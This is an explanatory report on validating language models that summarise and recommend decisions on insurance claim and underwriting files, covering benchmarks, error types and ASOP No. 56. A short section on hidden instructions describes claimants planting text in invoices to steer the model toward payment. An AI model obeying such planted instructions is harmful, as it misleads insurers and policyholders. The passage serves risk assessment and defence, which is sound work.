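# Validating Generative AI in Insurance Underwriting and Claims under Actuarial Standards

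## How insurers use language models and why the models must be validated

Insurers use large language models (LLMs) to process the paperwork they rely on when deciding whether to insure someone, what to charge, and how much to pay on a claim. An LLM is an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text from written instructions and supplied documents. Validating a model means checking that its output is good enough for its intended purpose, using evidence gathered separately from the model's development. Insurers have validated statistical models for decades, and actuaries, who do the mathematics of insurance, have written standards for models. But they developed those standards around models that turn numbers into other numbers. An LLM turns a file of letters, invoices and medical notes into prose, and it is much less clear what evidence would show that the prose is good enough.

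### Underwriting and claims handling

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms. Someone applying for life insurance answers questions about age, smoking and past illness, and the insurer may also obtain laboratory results and doctors' records. An underwriter then places the applicant in a risk class, which sets the premium, or declines the application. Commercial underwriting starts with a "submission", typically a broker's email with application forms, a list of buildings or vehicles and a history of past losses, in no fixed format. Someone has to convert all this information into fields that pricing software can use. Reading the documents is slow. The reinsurer SCOR has noted that reviewing medical records often takes several hours, according to Insurance Business' *SCOR highlights GenAI opportunities and risks*.

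Claims handling begins when a policyholder reports a loss. An adjuster checks that the policy was in force and covers the event, collects evidence such as photographs, repair estimates or medical reports, and works out the amount owed. The adjuster then pays the claim in full, pays part of it or denies it. Most insurers sort claims first. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) describes a triage process in which simple claims go to fast settlement (small ones without any human review), complex claims go to adjusters and suspicious ones go to investigators. Sorting a claim incorrectly can delay payment. Health insurers also decide before treatment whether to cover what a doctor proposes, a step called prior authorization.

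### What the models do

The narrowest use is extracting specific facts from free text. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, demonstrate this on 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims, each with ordinary data fields (age, wages, marital status) and a short description of the accident. They prompted an LLM to extract three facts from each description: the number of body parts injured, the main body part injured, and the verb describing the cause of injury. They grouped the LLM's 224 different wordings for the body part into 8 categories and its 175 wordings for the cause into 13. They then fitted two models to predict the logarithm of each claim's final cost, one with the extracted facts and one without. Adding the facts raised the share of variation explained from 27% to 51% and cut the typical error (the root mean squared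 error) by 18%.

This large gain shows that the extracted facts were right often enough to help on average across 3,000 claims. It does not show how often the LLM named the wrong body part, which an insurer needs to know when deciding one worker's claim. Hatzesberger and Nonneman relied on human review to judge the extractions, and wrote that they knew of no standardized method for measuring an LLM's accuracy.

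Summarising comes next. Here the output also determines what the reader does not see, since an adjuster who works from a two-page summary of a 300-page file may never open the rest. LLMs also draft text for customers, from emails to plain-language versions of the statements that health insurers send after treatment. Further along, a system can recommend a decision. The American Academy of Actuaries describes AI that makes an initial decision on an application, by approving it, assigning a price tier or requesting more information, and AI that reviews claim notes at renewal to flag policies whose coverage the insurer might change. (Not all of these systems are LLMs; insurers automated simple underwriting decisions long before LLMs existed.)

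Agentic AI is the most autonomous use. It carries out several steps towards a goal and can act through software tools without a person's input at each step. For a claim, an agent could look up the policy, calculate the amount owed and issue the payment.

The type of AI system does not reliably indicate how much is at stake. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, made this point to US regulators in August 2026, in a presentation recorded in the minutes of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026), through which state regulators write model rules and examination tools. An agent that processes narrowly defined policy amendments may need less oversight than one that pays claims. Imsirovic would consider how important the decision is, how much the system can do alone, whether the company can explain a result, how quickly the system can change,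 and how much the insurer depends on an outside supplier. A tool that extracts facts from medical records only assists a person, but an extraction error can set the price of a life insurance policy for decades.

### How common each use is

Published adoption figures run from about 20% to over 90%, mostly because the surveys count different things.

The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, ran the most useful survey on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new content such as summaries or letters. Its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) drew responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries, which write about 80% of EU premiums according to an estimate reported by iason (2026). DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of these insurers already used generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage,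 so 65% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of insurers that regularly use an LLM on customers' files. According to EIOPA's summary of the results (2026), 64% of the reported uses were in the back office, including data extraction from medical reports and assistants for underwriters, and 36% were in customer-facing tools such as chatbots. Only 84 of the 957 uses, about 9%, were agentic.

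American figures mostly cover AI of all kinds. AM Best surveyed 152 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on an insurer's behalf) in November 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026) reported that about 20% considered themselves at an advanced stage. Live use was highest in IT, at 38%, and administration, at 27%, while claims and underwriting departments were at varying stages of exploring and piloting AI. In the same survey, 68% of respondents got at least some of their AI from third parties, but Insurance Journal (2026) noted that only 18% regarded the risk in third-party models as a challenge.

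Life insurers appear to be further along, at least by their own account. Insurance Business' *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting* describes a 2026 Pacific Life survey of more than 100 underwriting and insurance executives. Around 20% reported that AI was fully integrated into daily work, 24% regularly used it as decision support, and 38% were piloting it. A Gallagher survey from February 2026, which SCOR cites, found that 80% of life and health insurers had deployed generative AI in at least one core function. Both results could be true, since a company with one tool in one department would count toward the 80%.

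The highest figure comes from health insurance, where Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reported that 86 of 93 companies (92%) used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. The survey's definition of AI included ordinary statistical models, so the figure is weak evidence about LLM use. For individual health plans, 52 companies listed approving prior authorization requests among their uses of AI, and only 9 listed denying them. Insurers seem far more willing to automate approvals, which patients will not contest, than denials.

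The best recent figures on AI systems that act alone cover all of British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 105 firms, including insurers, detailed questions about AI agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the answers. Agents that support human decisions were in use at 80% of the firms, agents that act within preset rules at 46%, and agents that need human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes.

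Imsirovic gives the most direct account of the tasks insurers use AI for, though it is based on conversations and he had seen little documentation. Insurers typically tell AM Best either that they do not use AI in underwriting or that they monitor it. Those that do use it in underwriting usually use it to turn unstructured submissions into structured data, and in claims the usual use is summarising files for adjusters. Agents are mostly in early pilots. Supervisors may not know much more, since IAIS (2025), the international association of insurance supervisors, found that its members lacked detailed information on how insurers use AI. Extraction and summarising are probably the common uses in underwriting and claims, with recommendations rarer and unsupervised action rarer still, but nobody has a precise count.

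### Readable coefficients and generated text

The model that insurers and their regulators know best is the generalized linear model (GLM), which became the foundation of many rating plans in the 1990s, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. A GLM predicts an average outcome from a weighted sum of known characteristics. For car insurance, a simple one might be:

log(expected claims per year) = −3.00 + 0.47 × (driver is under 25) + further terms

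The weights, called coefficients, can be interpreted directly. When the further terms are zero, a driver of 25 or over has an expected 0.05 claims a year, because e to the power −3.00 is about 0.05. A younger driver has 1.6 times as many, or 0.08, because e to the power 0.47 is 1.6. Anyone who doubts that young drivers cause 60% more claims can therefore challenge that specific coefficient.

The errors are just as easy to study. Suppose the insurer covers 12,500 such young drivers, and the model predicts 1,000 claims but the insurer receives 1,150. Chance alone would usually move the total by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), so it does not explain a gap of 150. The model's predictions are about 15% too low for this group, and an actuary can correct them by raising the coefficient from 0.47 to about 0.61. Because the same inputs always give the same prediction, the error was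 the same for every driver in the group, and one correction fixes it for all of them.

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the instruction, the documents and whatever it has already written. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model usually has billions of coefficients, but none stands for the date of an accident or the size of a deductible. The words in the file usually make the right continuations more probable, but the model doesn't look up facts as a database query would. *Generative AI and Actuarial Work* (The Actuary Magazine, 2025) warned that identical inputs can produce different outputs over time. This can happen because the software often picks among probable tokens partly at random and because suppliers update their models.

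Readability is a less important difference than whether a model's output can be checked against later events. A GLM with legible coefficients can still discriminate unfairly, as the NAIC's latest draft examination questionnaire points out, and insurers already use machine-learning models whose workings nobody can read. Insurers can eventually compare a prediction about claims with the actual number of claims, but no later event reveals what the correct summary of a file would have been, so someone has to go back to the file and decide whether the summary is right.

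According to DLA Piper's account of the EIOPA survey, 38% of respondents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages from the insurer's own documents and adds them to the prompt. Another 21% retrain a model on internal data, and 27% use models as supplied. A change to the prompt or the fetched documents can alter the output even when the model stays the same, so insurers need to validate the whole system.

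### Actuaries, standards, guidance and law

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events. They set premiums, calculate how much money an insurer must hold for claims it has yet to pay, and advise on whether the company can survive a bad year. Three kinds of rules, which are easily confused, apply to their models and to the insurers that use them.

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board issues actuarial standards of practice (ASOPs), such as ASOP No. 56 on modeling. These standards bind individual actuaries, who risk professional discipline if they ignore one. Regulators' guidance is addressed to companies and explains how a regulator reads existing law and what it expects to see. One example is the NAIC's December 2023 Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect in a state when that state adopts it. A law, such as a state's ban on unfair claims practices,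 binds the company whether or not any guidance exists. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) takes the position that existing insurance laws apply in the same way whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision.

If an LLM's mistake leads to a wrongful denial, the insurer may have broken the law, and an examiner may find that it fell short of the guidance. Any actuary who took part in the work may also have breached an actuarial standard.

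### A hypothetical insurer

The worked examples in later sections concern one hypothetical insurer that handles 200,000 claim files a year, or about 800 each working day. An LLM reads every file and writes a summary that ends with a suggestion to pay the claim, pay a stated part of it, or deny it. An adjuster sees the summary and makes the decision.

This insurer faces model risk, which is the risk of harm from relying on a model that represents its subject badly, or from misusing or misreading a model. Even an accurate summary can cause harm through misuse if adjusters rely on it instead of the full file and miss something it left out for brevity.

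The most important errors to catch are material errors, which could change an underwriting or claims decision or the amount paid. Suppose a homeowner's policy began on 1 April and a plumber's report dates a burst pipe to 14 April. Misspelling the plumber's name in the model's summary would not affect the claim, but giving the date as 14 March would make the loss appear to predate the policy and change the suggestion from payment to denial. To find out how often material errors occur, the insurer needs to score the model's output against a reference set, which is a sample of real files with answers agreed by experts.

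The insurer cannot get the same information from its accounts. Suppose 1% of the summaries, or 2,000 files a year, contain a material error, and adjusters accept every suggestion. The insurer overpays 1,000 of these claims by $2,000 each and underpays the other 1,000 by the same amount. The errors cancel, so total claim payments are correct. A correct total would be a good sign for a GLM that predicts the average cost of a group, but here it hides the 1,000 underpaid policyholders. The insurer will find them only by comparing summaries with files.

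## How language models go wrong on insurance files

The kinds of error that LLMs make on insurance files differ in how easily a reader would notice them and in how far newer models have reduced them. An adjuster who doubts a date in a summary can check it against one page of the file, but a summary that leaves out a diagnosis gives the adjuster nothing to check.

### Invented facts

An LLM sometimes states something that appears nowhere in the file, an error called a hallucination. Suppose a life insurance applicant's records list "former smoker" but give no quitting date. A summary that adds "quit in 2019" could put the applicant in a cheaper risk class, and nothing in the summary would show that the year was invented.

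*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) tested models on 300 underwriting tasks with a simulated user. When the task was to recommend insurance products, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, named products not in the guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. The paper attributes such errors to general knowledge from training, which can lead a model to suggest a plausible product that the insurer doesn't sell.

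A model is particularly at risk of inventing an answer when the file does not contain one, so it matters whether the model will decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In fall 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The next lowest was 8%, for a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, so a low rate does not mean that a model knows much.

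These rates are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition suggests, about 12 answers in 100 were wrong and 9 were partial or refused. Its hallucination rate would then be 12 of the 21 answers that weren't right, or 57%. A model that answered 40 of 100 questions correctly but had a 4% hallucination rate would give two or three wrong answers. An insurer might well prefer the second model for filling in fields from a medical record, since an underwriter who sees a blank field knows to check the record.

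The test measures recall of facts from training, but an insurer's model has the file to work from. The rate therefore roughly indicates what a model does when the file lacks an answer, but it is a poor guide to how often the model's summaries contain made-up details.

### Omitted facts

Suppose a worker files a claim for a back injury, and one of the 80 visit notes in the file, written two years before the accident, describes pain in the same disc. A summary that omits that note can be true in every sentence and still mislead the adjuster about what caused the injury.

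The test on long medical records in Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* (2026) provides the best current evidence on omissions. Wisedocs, a vendor of record-review software, wrote ten synthetic cases, each with 50 to 150 medical summaries. Artificial Analysis runs the 60 hardest questions three times on each model. Other LLMs judge whether each response is accurate, meaning nothing in it is wrong, and complete, meaning it covers the reasoning and evidence in a human's reference answer.

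In the fall 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, the best accuracy was 98.9%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and the best completeness was 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. No model passed overall on more than 43.9% of responses. A response fails on completeness if it skips one step of the reference answer's reasoning, so many of these omissions would not be material errors on a real claim. One pair of judges also agreed on accuracy only 62% of the time, even after recalibration. Still, the gap of more than 30 points between the best accuracy and the best completeness suggests that the strongest models now leave things out much more often than they get things wrong.

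### Negation and dates

Medical notes are full of negatives, such as "no evidence of malignancy" or "denies chest pain", and a summary that leaves out the "no" or "denies" reverses the meaning. A claim file also usually contains the dates of the loss, the report, the invoice and the start of the policy, and a summary can attach the wrong date to an event.

Noticing that something is missing from a record is harder still. In one Wisedocs question, the model must say whether a patient's formal refusal of surgery appears anywhere in the record, and the correct answer is no. *LongHealth* (2025), an earlier test on long clinical documents, concluded that models were not accurate enough for reliable clinical use, especially when they had to identify missing information. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering* (2025) found that retrieving relevant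 passages for the model helped with some difficult questions, but that models still struggled with questions about time. This is plausible, because the order of events is often spread over many notes and a search may return only some of them. Both papers predate the current models.

### Wrong policy terms

A model can misapply a contract even when it gets every fact right. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) compared three LLMs on life insurance contracts and scenarios. In one scenario, the owner wants to borrow against the policy about a year after it began. One contract had no loan clause, so the correct label was "not applicable", but all three models chose "denied", as if the contract prohibited loans. In a claim, the same mistake could produce a denial letter that cites an exclusion the policy does not contain.

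Models can also misjudge real exclusions. *InsClaimBench* (2026), the most detailed test of claims decisions so far, checked whether models could tell if a contractual exclusion applied to an expense. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got this wrong in 44% of the relevant property claims. A few words can decide such questions. For example, a car policy from the materials behind *Prompting from the bench* (2025) covers accessories only "while in or on the car", so a claim for a roof rack damaged while stored in a garage would fail.

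One response is to have the LLM find the policy language and conventional software apply the rules. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes such a system for medical coverage policies. The system improved the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false findings, by a modest 4.5%.

### Faulty arithmetic

Suppose a burst pipe causes $9,400 of damage, the deductible is $1,000 and the policy caps water damage at $5,000. If the policy subtracts the deductible from the loss before applying the cap, the insurer owes $5,000. If it subtracts the deductible from the capped amount, the insurer owes $4,000. Giving the model a calculator would prevent subtraction errors, but the model would still have to choose the right order.

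*Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma et al., 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,430 insurance questions. Scores on actuarial questions ranged from 16 out of 100 for a small finance model to 86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 30. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 54 with step-by-step reasoning and 37 without it. General-purpose models mostly scored below 60 at predicting disease risk from medical examination reports, a task close to life underwriting. Because these were set questions with prepared answers, the scores measure knowledge of insurance and give very little evidence of how a model would handle a disordered file.

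### Instructions hidden in documents

Much of a claim file comes from people who want the claim paid. An LLM receives the insurer's instructions and the submitted documents as one stream of text, so an instruction in an invoice to recommend payment can affect its output. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the inserted text may be invisible to a human reader. People cause these errors deliberately, so past frequency is a poor guide to future frequency, and an accuracy test on honest files does not measure the model's vulnerability to them.

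### From single judgments to whole claims

Small error rates add up quickly within a claim. *InsClaimBench* contains 3,780 synthetic files covering car, property and health insurance. Each file requires about 23 true-or-false judgments, then broader conclusions about eligibility, causation and coverage, and finally a decision on whether to pay and how much. It tested six models available in mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Sol got 95.5% of the individual judgments right, but got all of them right in only 36.9% of files. That is close to the roughly 35% expected if errors were independent (0.955 to the power 23).

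The six models made the right decision on payment in 74% to 80% of files, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, working on a sample of about 10% of the benchmark, averaged 97% on decisions and 96% on amounts. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they had the written rules and calculation methods, whereas the models did not receive the separate rule texts when they decided on payment.

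In 48% to 67% of all files, the models made the right decision but got at least one underlying judgment wrong. An insurer that scores only final decisions would count these files as successes, even though it may have to explain its reasons to the policyholder.

Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, worked with about 2 million real vehicle-warranty claims, full of technicians' shorthand and misspellings. They fine-tuned a small open model from DeepSeek, training it further on past claims to name the repair from the customer's complaint and the diagnosis. To compare it with untuned models of similar size, people scored 200 cases against the repair that the technician had recorded. The tuned model matched it in 81.5% of cases, and the untuned models matched it in 56% to 64% of the cases where they gave a usable answer. The 56% is based on 16 cases,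 because that model gave a usable answer in only 8% of the 200.

Mo and colleagues also examined 81 of 1,500 answers that an automated judge (another LLM) had scored poorly. In 17, the model left out a repair, for example listing an engine replacement but missing the heater hose. In 23 it named the wrong part, and in 6 the wrong action, for example saying a timing cover was replaced when the technician had only resealed it. The other 35 differed from the record mainly in wording or level of detail. The judge probably missed many errors, since it flagged about 5% of answers while the human scorers failed 18.5% of their smaller sample.

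The paper's comparison with commercial models released up to February 2026 is weaker evidence. It measured how closely each answer's text resembled the technician's, and on that measure OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4o mini. Differences in phrasing could easily explain that result.

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on 20 synthetic medical claims. The model read each document separately and then combined its findings into 14 variables, such as injury severity and litigation risk. Two pharmacists rated the results from 1 to 5 on ten measures of quality, and their averages were 4.01 and 4.22. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and they differed by at least two points on 38 of 200 items. These ratings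 also cannot be converted into the error rate that an insurer needs.

The result is also limited because the files were synthetic. An LLM wrote the clinical notes. It also wrote the adjuster's notes, phone transcripts and letters from one master profile for each claim, which kept the facts consistent between documents. Real files contain bad scans, handwriting in margins and witnesses who contradict each other. Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs also recognise the patterns in LLM-written text well, so the test may have been easier than the real task.

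They then used severity categories of this kind to estimate IBNR, the money an insurer sets aside for claim costs that have not yet appeared in its data. On 420 synthetic claims, splitting claims by severity reduced the error in IBNR from 6.5% to 4.0%. The difference, about $20,000 on total costs of $28 million, was not statistically significant. Both this gain and the much larger one that Hatzesberger and Nonneman found in predicting claim costs measure the value of extraction across a whole portfolio, where recording the wrong injury on one claim only slightly weakens the result.

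### Why the errors are hard to predict

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so identical runs can give different answers. How much this matters depends on the question. When Hatzesberger and Nonneman repeatedly extracted solvency ratios and discount rates from insurers' annual reports, they got the same numbers every time, and only the wording of longer text answers varied. On a borderline claim, the recommendation itself can change between runs. If a model would wrongly suggest denial in 30% of runs on a particular file, there is a 70% chance that a single test run won't show the error and a 34% chance that none of three runs will. Making the software always choose the most probable token removes most of this variation, but the model may then make the same mistake every time.

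Small changes to a file can also change answers that should stay the same. *InsClaimBench* altered only selected facts in its files. When those changes should not have affected a broader conclusion, such as whether the claim met the contract's requirements, the models changed the conclusion anyway in 6% to 16% of cases. Errors were more common when the new facts did require a different conclusion. Models that had been right about the original file then got the altered version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. The wording of the insurer's instructions also matters. In Mo and colleagues' experiment, telling the untuned DeepSeek model exactly how to format its answer raised the share of usable answers from 8% to 29.5%. Document order can have an effect too, because the model calculates each new token from everything before it. Two adjusters who upload the same letters in a different order may get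 different suggestions.

It would help if models could reliably flag uncertain output. Lieberthal and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each extraction, with encouraging results. Reviewers agreed with more than 95% of the extractions that scored above 0.85, and with about 85% of those between 0.70 and 0.85. But the test used only 20 tidy claims, and the paper lists better calibration of the scores as future work. Even if each of 14 variables were 95% reliable and the errors were independent, about half of all claims would have at least one variable wrong. Facts the model omits get no score. The model also generates the scores the same way it generates the rest of its output, and the high rate at which even the most accurate model seems to guess is a reason to distrust them.

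The most serious difficulty for an insurer is that a single flaw can cause errors in many similar files. Mo and colleagues found 2,953 claims that mentioned damage to a tyre's sidewall, which a garage generally cannot repair safely. Technicians had repaired the tyre in only 4 of them. The untuned DeepSeek model, with formatting instructions, predicted a repair in 262 and an untuned Qwen model in 65, apparently because general car advice says punctures can often be patched. The tuned model predicted a repair in only one. In *InsClaimBench*, two models similarly misjudged the same property insurance rule in about 76% of the files where it applied.

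For the hypothetical insurer with 800 files a day, a 1% rate of material errors means about 8 a day. If the errors were independent, a day with more than 16 would be very rare. But suppose most of them occur because the model misreads one exclusion for frozen pipes. The summaries look excellent in mild weather. When a cold snap brings 300 frozen-pipe claims in a day, the model misjudges 44% of them and 132 households receive a wrong suggestion at once, though the average error rate over the year could still be 1%.

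A single correction could fix this error for the whole group, as with the GLM that underestimated claims from young drivers. But the GLM had a coefficient for young drivers, while an LLM has no such label for frozen pipes, so the insurer must work out which groups to check. Clustered errors also complicate sampling. A second LLM might miss the mistake too; for example, all three models made the same error on the missing loan clause.

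### Which errors newer models have reduced

False statements have become rarer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test of factual knowledge in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later the best score was 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. On long medical records, the best model is 98.9% accurate, which leaves little room for improvement.

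Calculation also appears to be improving. In *InsClaimBench*, the weakest model got both the decision and the amount right in 48% of files and the strongest in 73%. The six models were only 6 points apart on the decision alone, so the better models' advantage was mainly in working out the amount.

Models have improved much less at judging what happened and what caused it. All six were least accurate on this one of the three broader conclusions, scoring 70% to 76%, with little difference between weak and strong models. The strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, were not among the six and may do better. Even those models still often omit information, as the medical record results show. An insurer that runs a small, cheap model on its 200,000 files may also still see the older errors, including invented facts, at rates no longer found in the leading models.

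## What actuarial standards require and whom they bind

The main US actuarial standard on models, ASOP No. 56, took effect in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known. It requires actuaries to test models and validate their output. That duty extends to LLMs fairly easily, but the methods the standard lists are harder to apply because several of them assume that the right answer eventually appears in the data. Even with better methods, the standard would not cover every LLM an insurer uses, because it binds only actuaries and an insurer can put an LLM into its claims department without involving an actuary.

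### How an actuarial standard works

The Actuarial Standards Board has issued standards for US actuaries since 1988. A task force drafts each standard, and the board publishes it for one or more rounds of comment before voting. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, Modeling*, went through four drafts between 2013 and 2018. The board's work on modeling goes back to the late 1990s, when actuaries pricing earthquake and hurricane insurance had to rely on models that other professions had built, much as actuaries who use a vendor's LLM do now.

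The verb in an ASOP sentence determines how strictly it binds an actuary. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013) defines these verbs for all the other ASOPs. "Must" means the board expects no reasonable alternative, and it is rare. "Should" marks normal practice. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Must, Should, May* (2020) explains that an actuary can depart from a "should" but has to disclose the departure, the reason and the effect. "Should consider" is much weaker, because an actuary who considers the step and judges it inappropriate has complied and need not disclose anything. "May" introduces examples that the actuary is free to ignore.

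Under ASOP No. 56, an actuary using an LLM *should* validate its output, *should consider* keeping documentation and *may consider* a review by another professional. The actuary would breach the standard by skipping validation without disclosing it, but not by deciding against a second reviewer.

A breach can lead to a complaint to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which covers members of the five US-based actuarial organizations. The Board says it investigates and may counsel the actuary or recommend discipline, and the actuary's own organization then decides whether to impose it. Of the 138 cases the Board handled in 2025, 114 were confidential requests for guidance and only 24 were inquiries into an actuary's conduct (Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, 2026). It closed nine of the inquiries, two of them with a recommendation for discipline. The standards probably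 influence actuaries much more through training and advice than through fear of punishment.

### Whether an LLM is a model

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024) states that "GenAI is a model; thus ASOP No. 56 applies." The paper is not binding and does not explain how generative AI meets the standard's definition of a model. It covers actuaries' use of generative AI to support actuarial conclusions and excludes incidental uses such as writing aids.

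Section 2.8 of ASOP No. 56 defines a model as a "simplified representation of relationships among real world variables, entities, or events" that uses statistical, mathematical, non-quantitative or other concepts. Under this definition, a model has one component that takes in data and assumptions, a second that processes them, and a third that turns the output into useful business information.

The hypothetical insurer's system has all three components. Its prose counts as output because the standard's definition includes qualitative criteria for decisions.

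The "simplified representation" part is harder to apply. An LLM's coefficients represent which tokens tend to follow which others. When the system suggests paying or denying a claim, we can reasonably say it represents how a loss, a policy and an amount owed are related. A plain summary less obviously represents anything except a document. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Modeling—for Pension Actuaries* (2023), also non-binding, suggests that calculations that only summarise or reformat results might fall outside the standard. It makes an exception for a summary that people will use in place of the model it summarises.

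The pension paper was written with sums and averages in mind. A column of figures has one correct average, whereas an LLM summarizing a 300-page file has to select what matters and can select badly. An adjuster who reads the summary instead of the file also does almost exactly what the exception describes. The Academy's conclusion about generative AI therefore seems right for summaries and recommendations, though the Academy skips some steps in reaching it. The case for calling an LLM's work a model is weakest when the LLM only copies a date into a field.

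Even if the LLM is a model, the standard applies only when an actuary is performing actuarial services and the intended user's reliance on the output has a material effect for that user. The materiality test is fairly easy to meet. Under ASOP No. 1, an item is material if misstating or omitting it could influence an intended user's decision. An intended user is anyone the actuary identifies as able to rely on the output, which here means the adjuster. Misdating the burst pipe could change the adjuster's decision, so the error is material even if $2,000 is trivial in the insurer's accounts. However, the policyholder who loses the $2,000 is not automatically an intended user.

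### Purpose, structure and understanding

Section 3.1 of ASOP No. 56 requires the actuary to understand the model's intended purpose, which the standard ties to the particular assignment. A vendor's tests of a general-purpose LLM therefore do not settle whether it suits an insurer's claims. The insurer has to state the purpose fairly precisely. An omission from an LLM's summary of a claim file wastes some time if the adjuster uses the summary to find the right pages, but it can cause a policyholder to lose the claim if the adjuster reads the summary instead of the file. Adjusters under pressure may gradually move from the first use to the second, which changes the purpose even if the software stays the same.

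The actuary should also assess whether the model's structure suits that purpose. For an LLM system, the structure includes the prompt, the software that retrieves documents and any ordinary code that does calculations. Several of the standard's considerations translate directly:

- **Level of detail.** A two-page limit may suit a broken windscreen and be far too short for a back injury with 80 visit notes.
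- **Form of the model.** The actuary can ask whether the LLM should calculate the payment or only find the deductible and the cap for other software to use.
- **Overfitting.** This means fitting the development data so closely that accuracy falls on other data. Staff who revise a prompt 30 times until it handles the same 50 files correctly have probably overfitted it.

An actuary who designs or modifies a model should also consider whether the model can identify the volatility of its output. A statistical model can give a range around a predicted cost, but an LLM usually gives one answer, so the insurer has to run the same file several times to see whether the answer changes.

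Section 3.2 covers what the actuary should understand before giving an opinion on a model or communicating its results, including the model's basic operations, important dependencies, major sensitivities, known weaknesses, and practical limits such as poor data or lack of time. An actuary can learn the basic operation of an LLM in an afternoon, and can also list its dependencies: the vendor's model version, the prompt wording, the scan quality, and the document order. Sensitivities are harder to determine. The actuary has to find them by experiment, because no coefficient shows how much the result depends on one sentence in a doctor's letter.

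The word "known" narrows the duty to understand a model's weaknesses, because under ASOP No. 1 it normally means that the actuary had actual knowledge at the time. An actuary who has never heard that LLMs omit more than they misstate has arguably not breached that duty. This matters little for a type of model that is 20 years old, since most practitioners know its faults. But if the vendor replaced an LLM last month, perhaps nobody knows the new model's faults yet, and the duty to look for them has to come from the standard's provisions on testing.

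### Testing and validation

Section 3.6 of ASOP No. 56 requires the actuary to evaluate model risk and, if appropriate, take reasonable steps to reduce it. How much mitigation is reasonable may depend on the model's purpose and complexity, the controls around it, recent changes, and the cost of mitigation compared with the risk it removes.

If the hypothetical insurer had a second person check every summary against the file, at 15 minutes each, the checks would take 50,000 hours a year. If the LLM suggests denial in 10% of files, checking only those would take 5,000 hours. The standard allows for this narrower check, but it would miss claims that the LLM wrongly suggests paying only in part. The amount of risk to reduce also depends on whose risk is counted. In the earlier example, the overpayments and underpayments cancelled out, so an insurer looking only at its own finances would see almost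 no risk to reduce. The standard's definition of model risk refers to "adverse consequences" and does not limit them to the insurer.

The standard separates model testing (3.6.1) from output validation (3.6.2). The actuary should do both. Each section lists methods the work "may include", and varying key assumptions is on both lists.

| Method in ASOP No. 56 | Closest counterpart for an LLM | Fit |
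| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconcile inputs with their source (3.6.1) | Check that every page of the file reached the model in readable form | Good |
| Check formulas, logic and table references (3.6.1) | Review the prompt, retrieval software and calculation code | Good for these parts, but no use for the LLM itself |
| Vary key assumptions (3.6.1, 3.6.2) | Change one fact in a file and see whether the output changes as it should | Good, but needs many files |
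| Reconcile with earlier runs (3.6.1) | Rerun the same files after changing the prompt or model | Good, with an allowance for random variation |
| Compare with historical results (3.6.2) | Compare suggestions with adjusters' past decisions | Partial |
| Test on hold-out data (3.6.2) | Test on files that played no part in building the system | Partial |
| Run statistical or analytical tests (3.6.2) | Look for impossible values and unusual totals | Partial |
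| Compare with an alternative model (3.6.2) | Run a second LLM or a simpler model | Poor for shared errors |

Reconciling inputs takes little effort but is easy to overlook. If a file has 260 pages and the system accepts only 200, a note about an earlier back injury may be in the 60 pages that the LLM never receives. A page count would reveal an omission that a close study of the LLM would miss.

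Sensitivity testing also works well. The model's suggestion should change if the burst pipe is dated before the start of the policy, but not if the plumber is renamed. *InsClaimBench* altered its files in this way, and the models often failed. The results are hard to generalise, however. One test of a GLM's coefficient covers every driver it applies to, but a correct response to a changed date in one claim file is only weak evidence that the model will handle the next file correctly.

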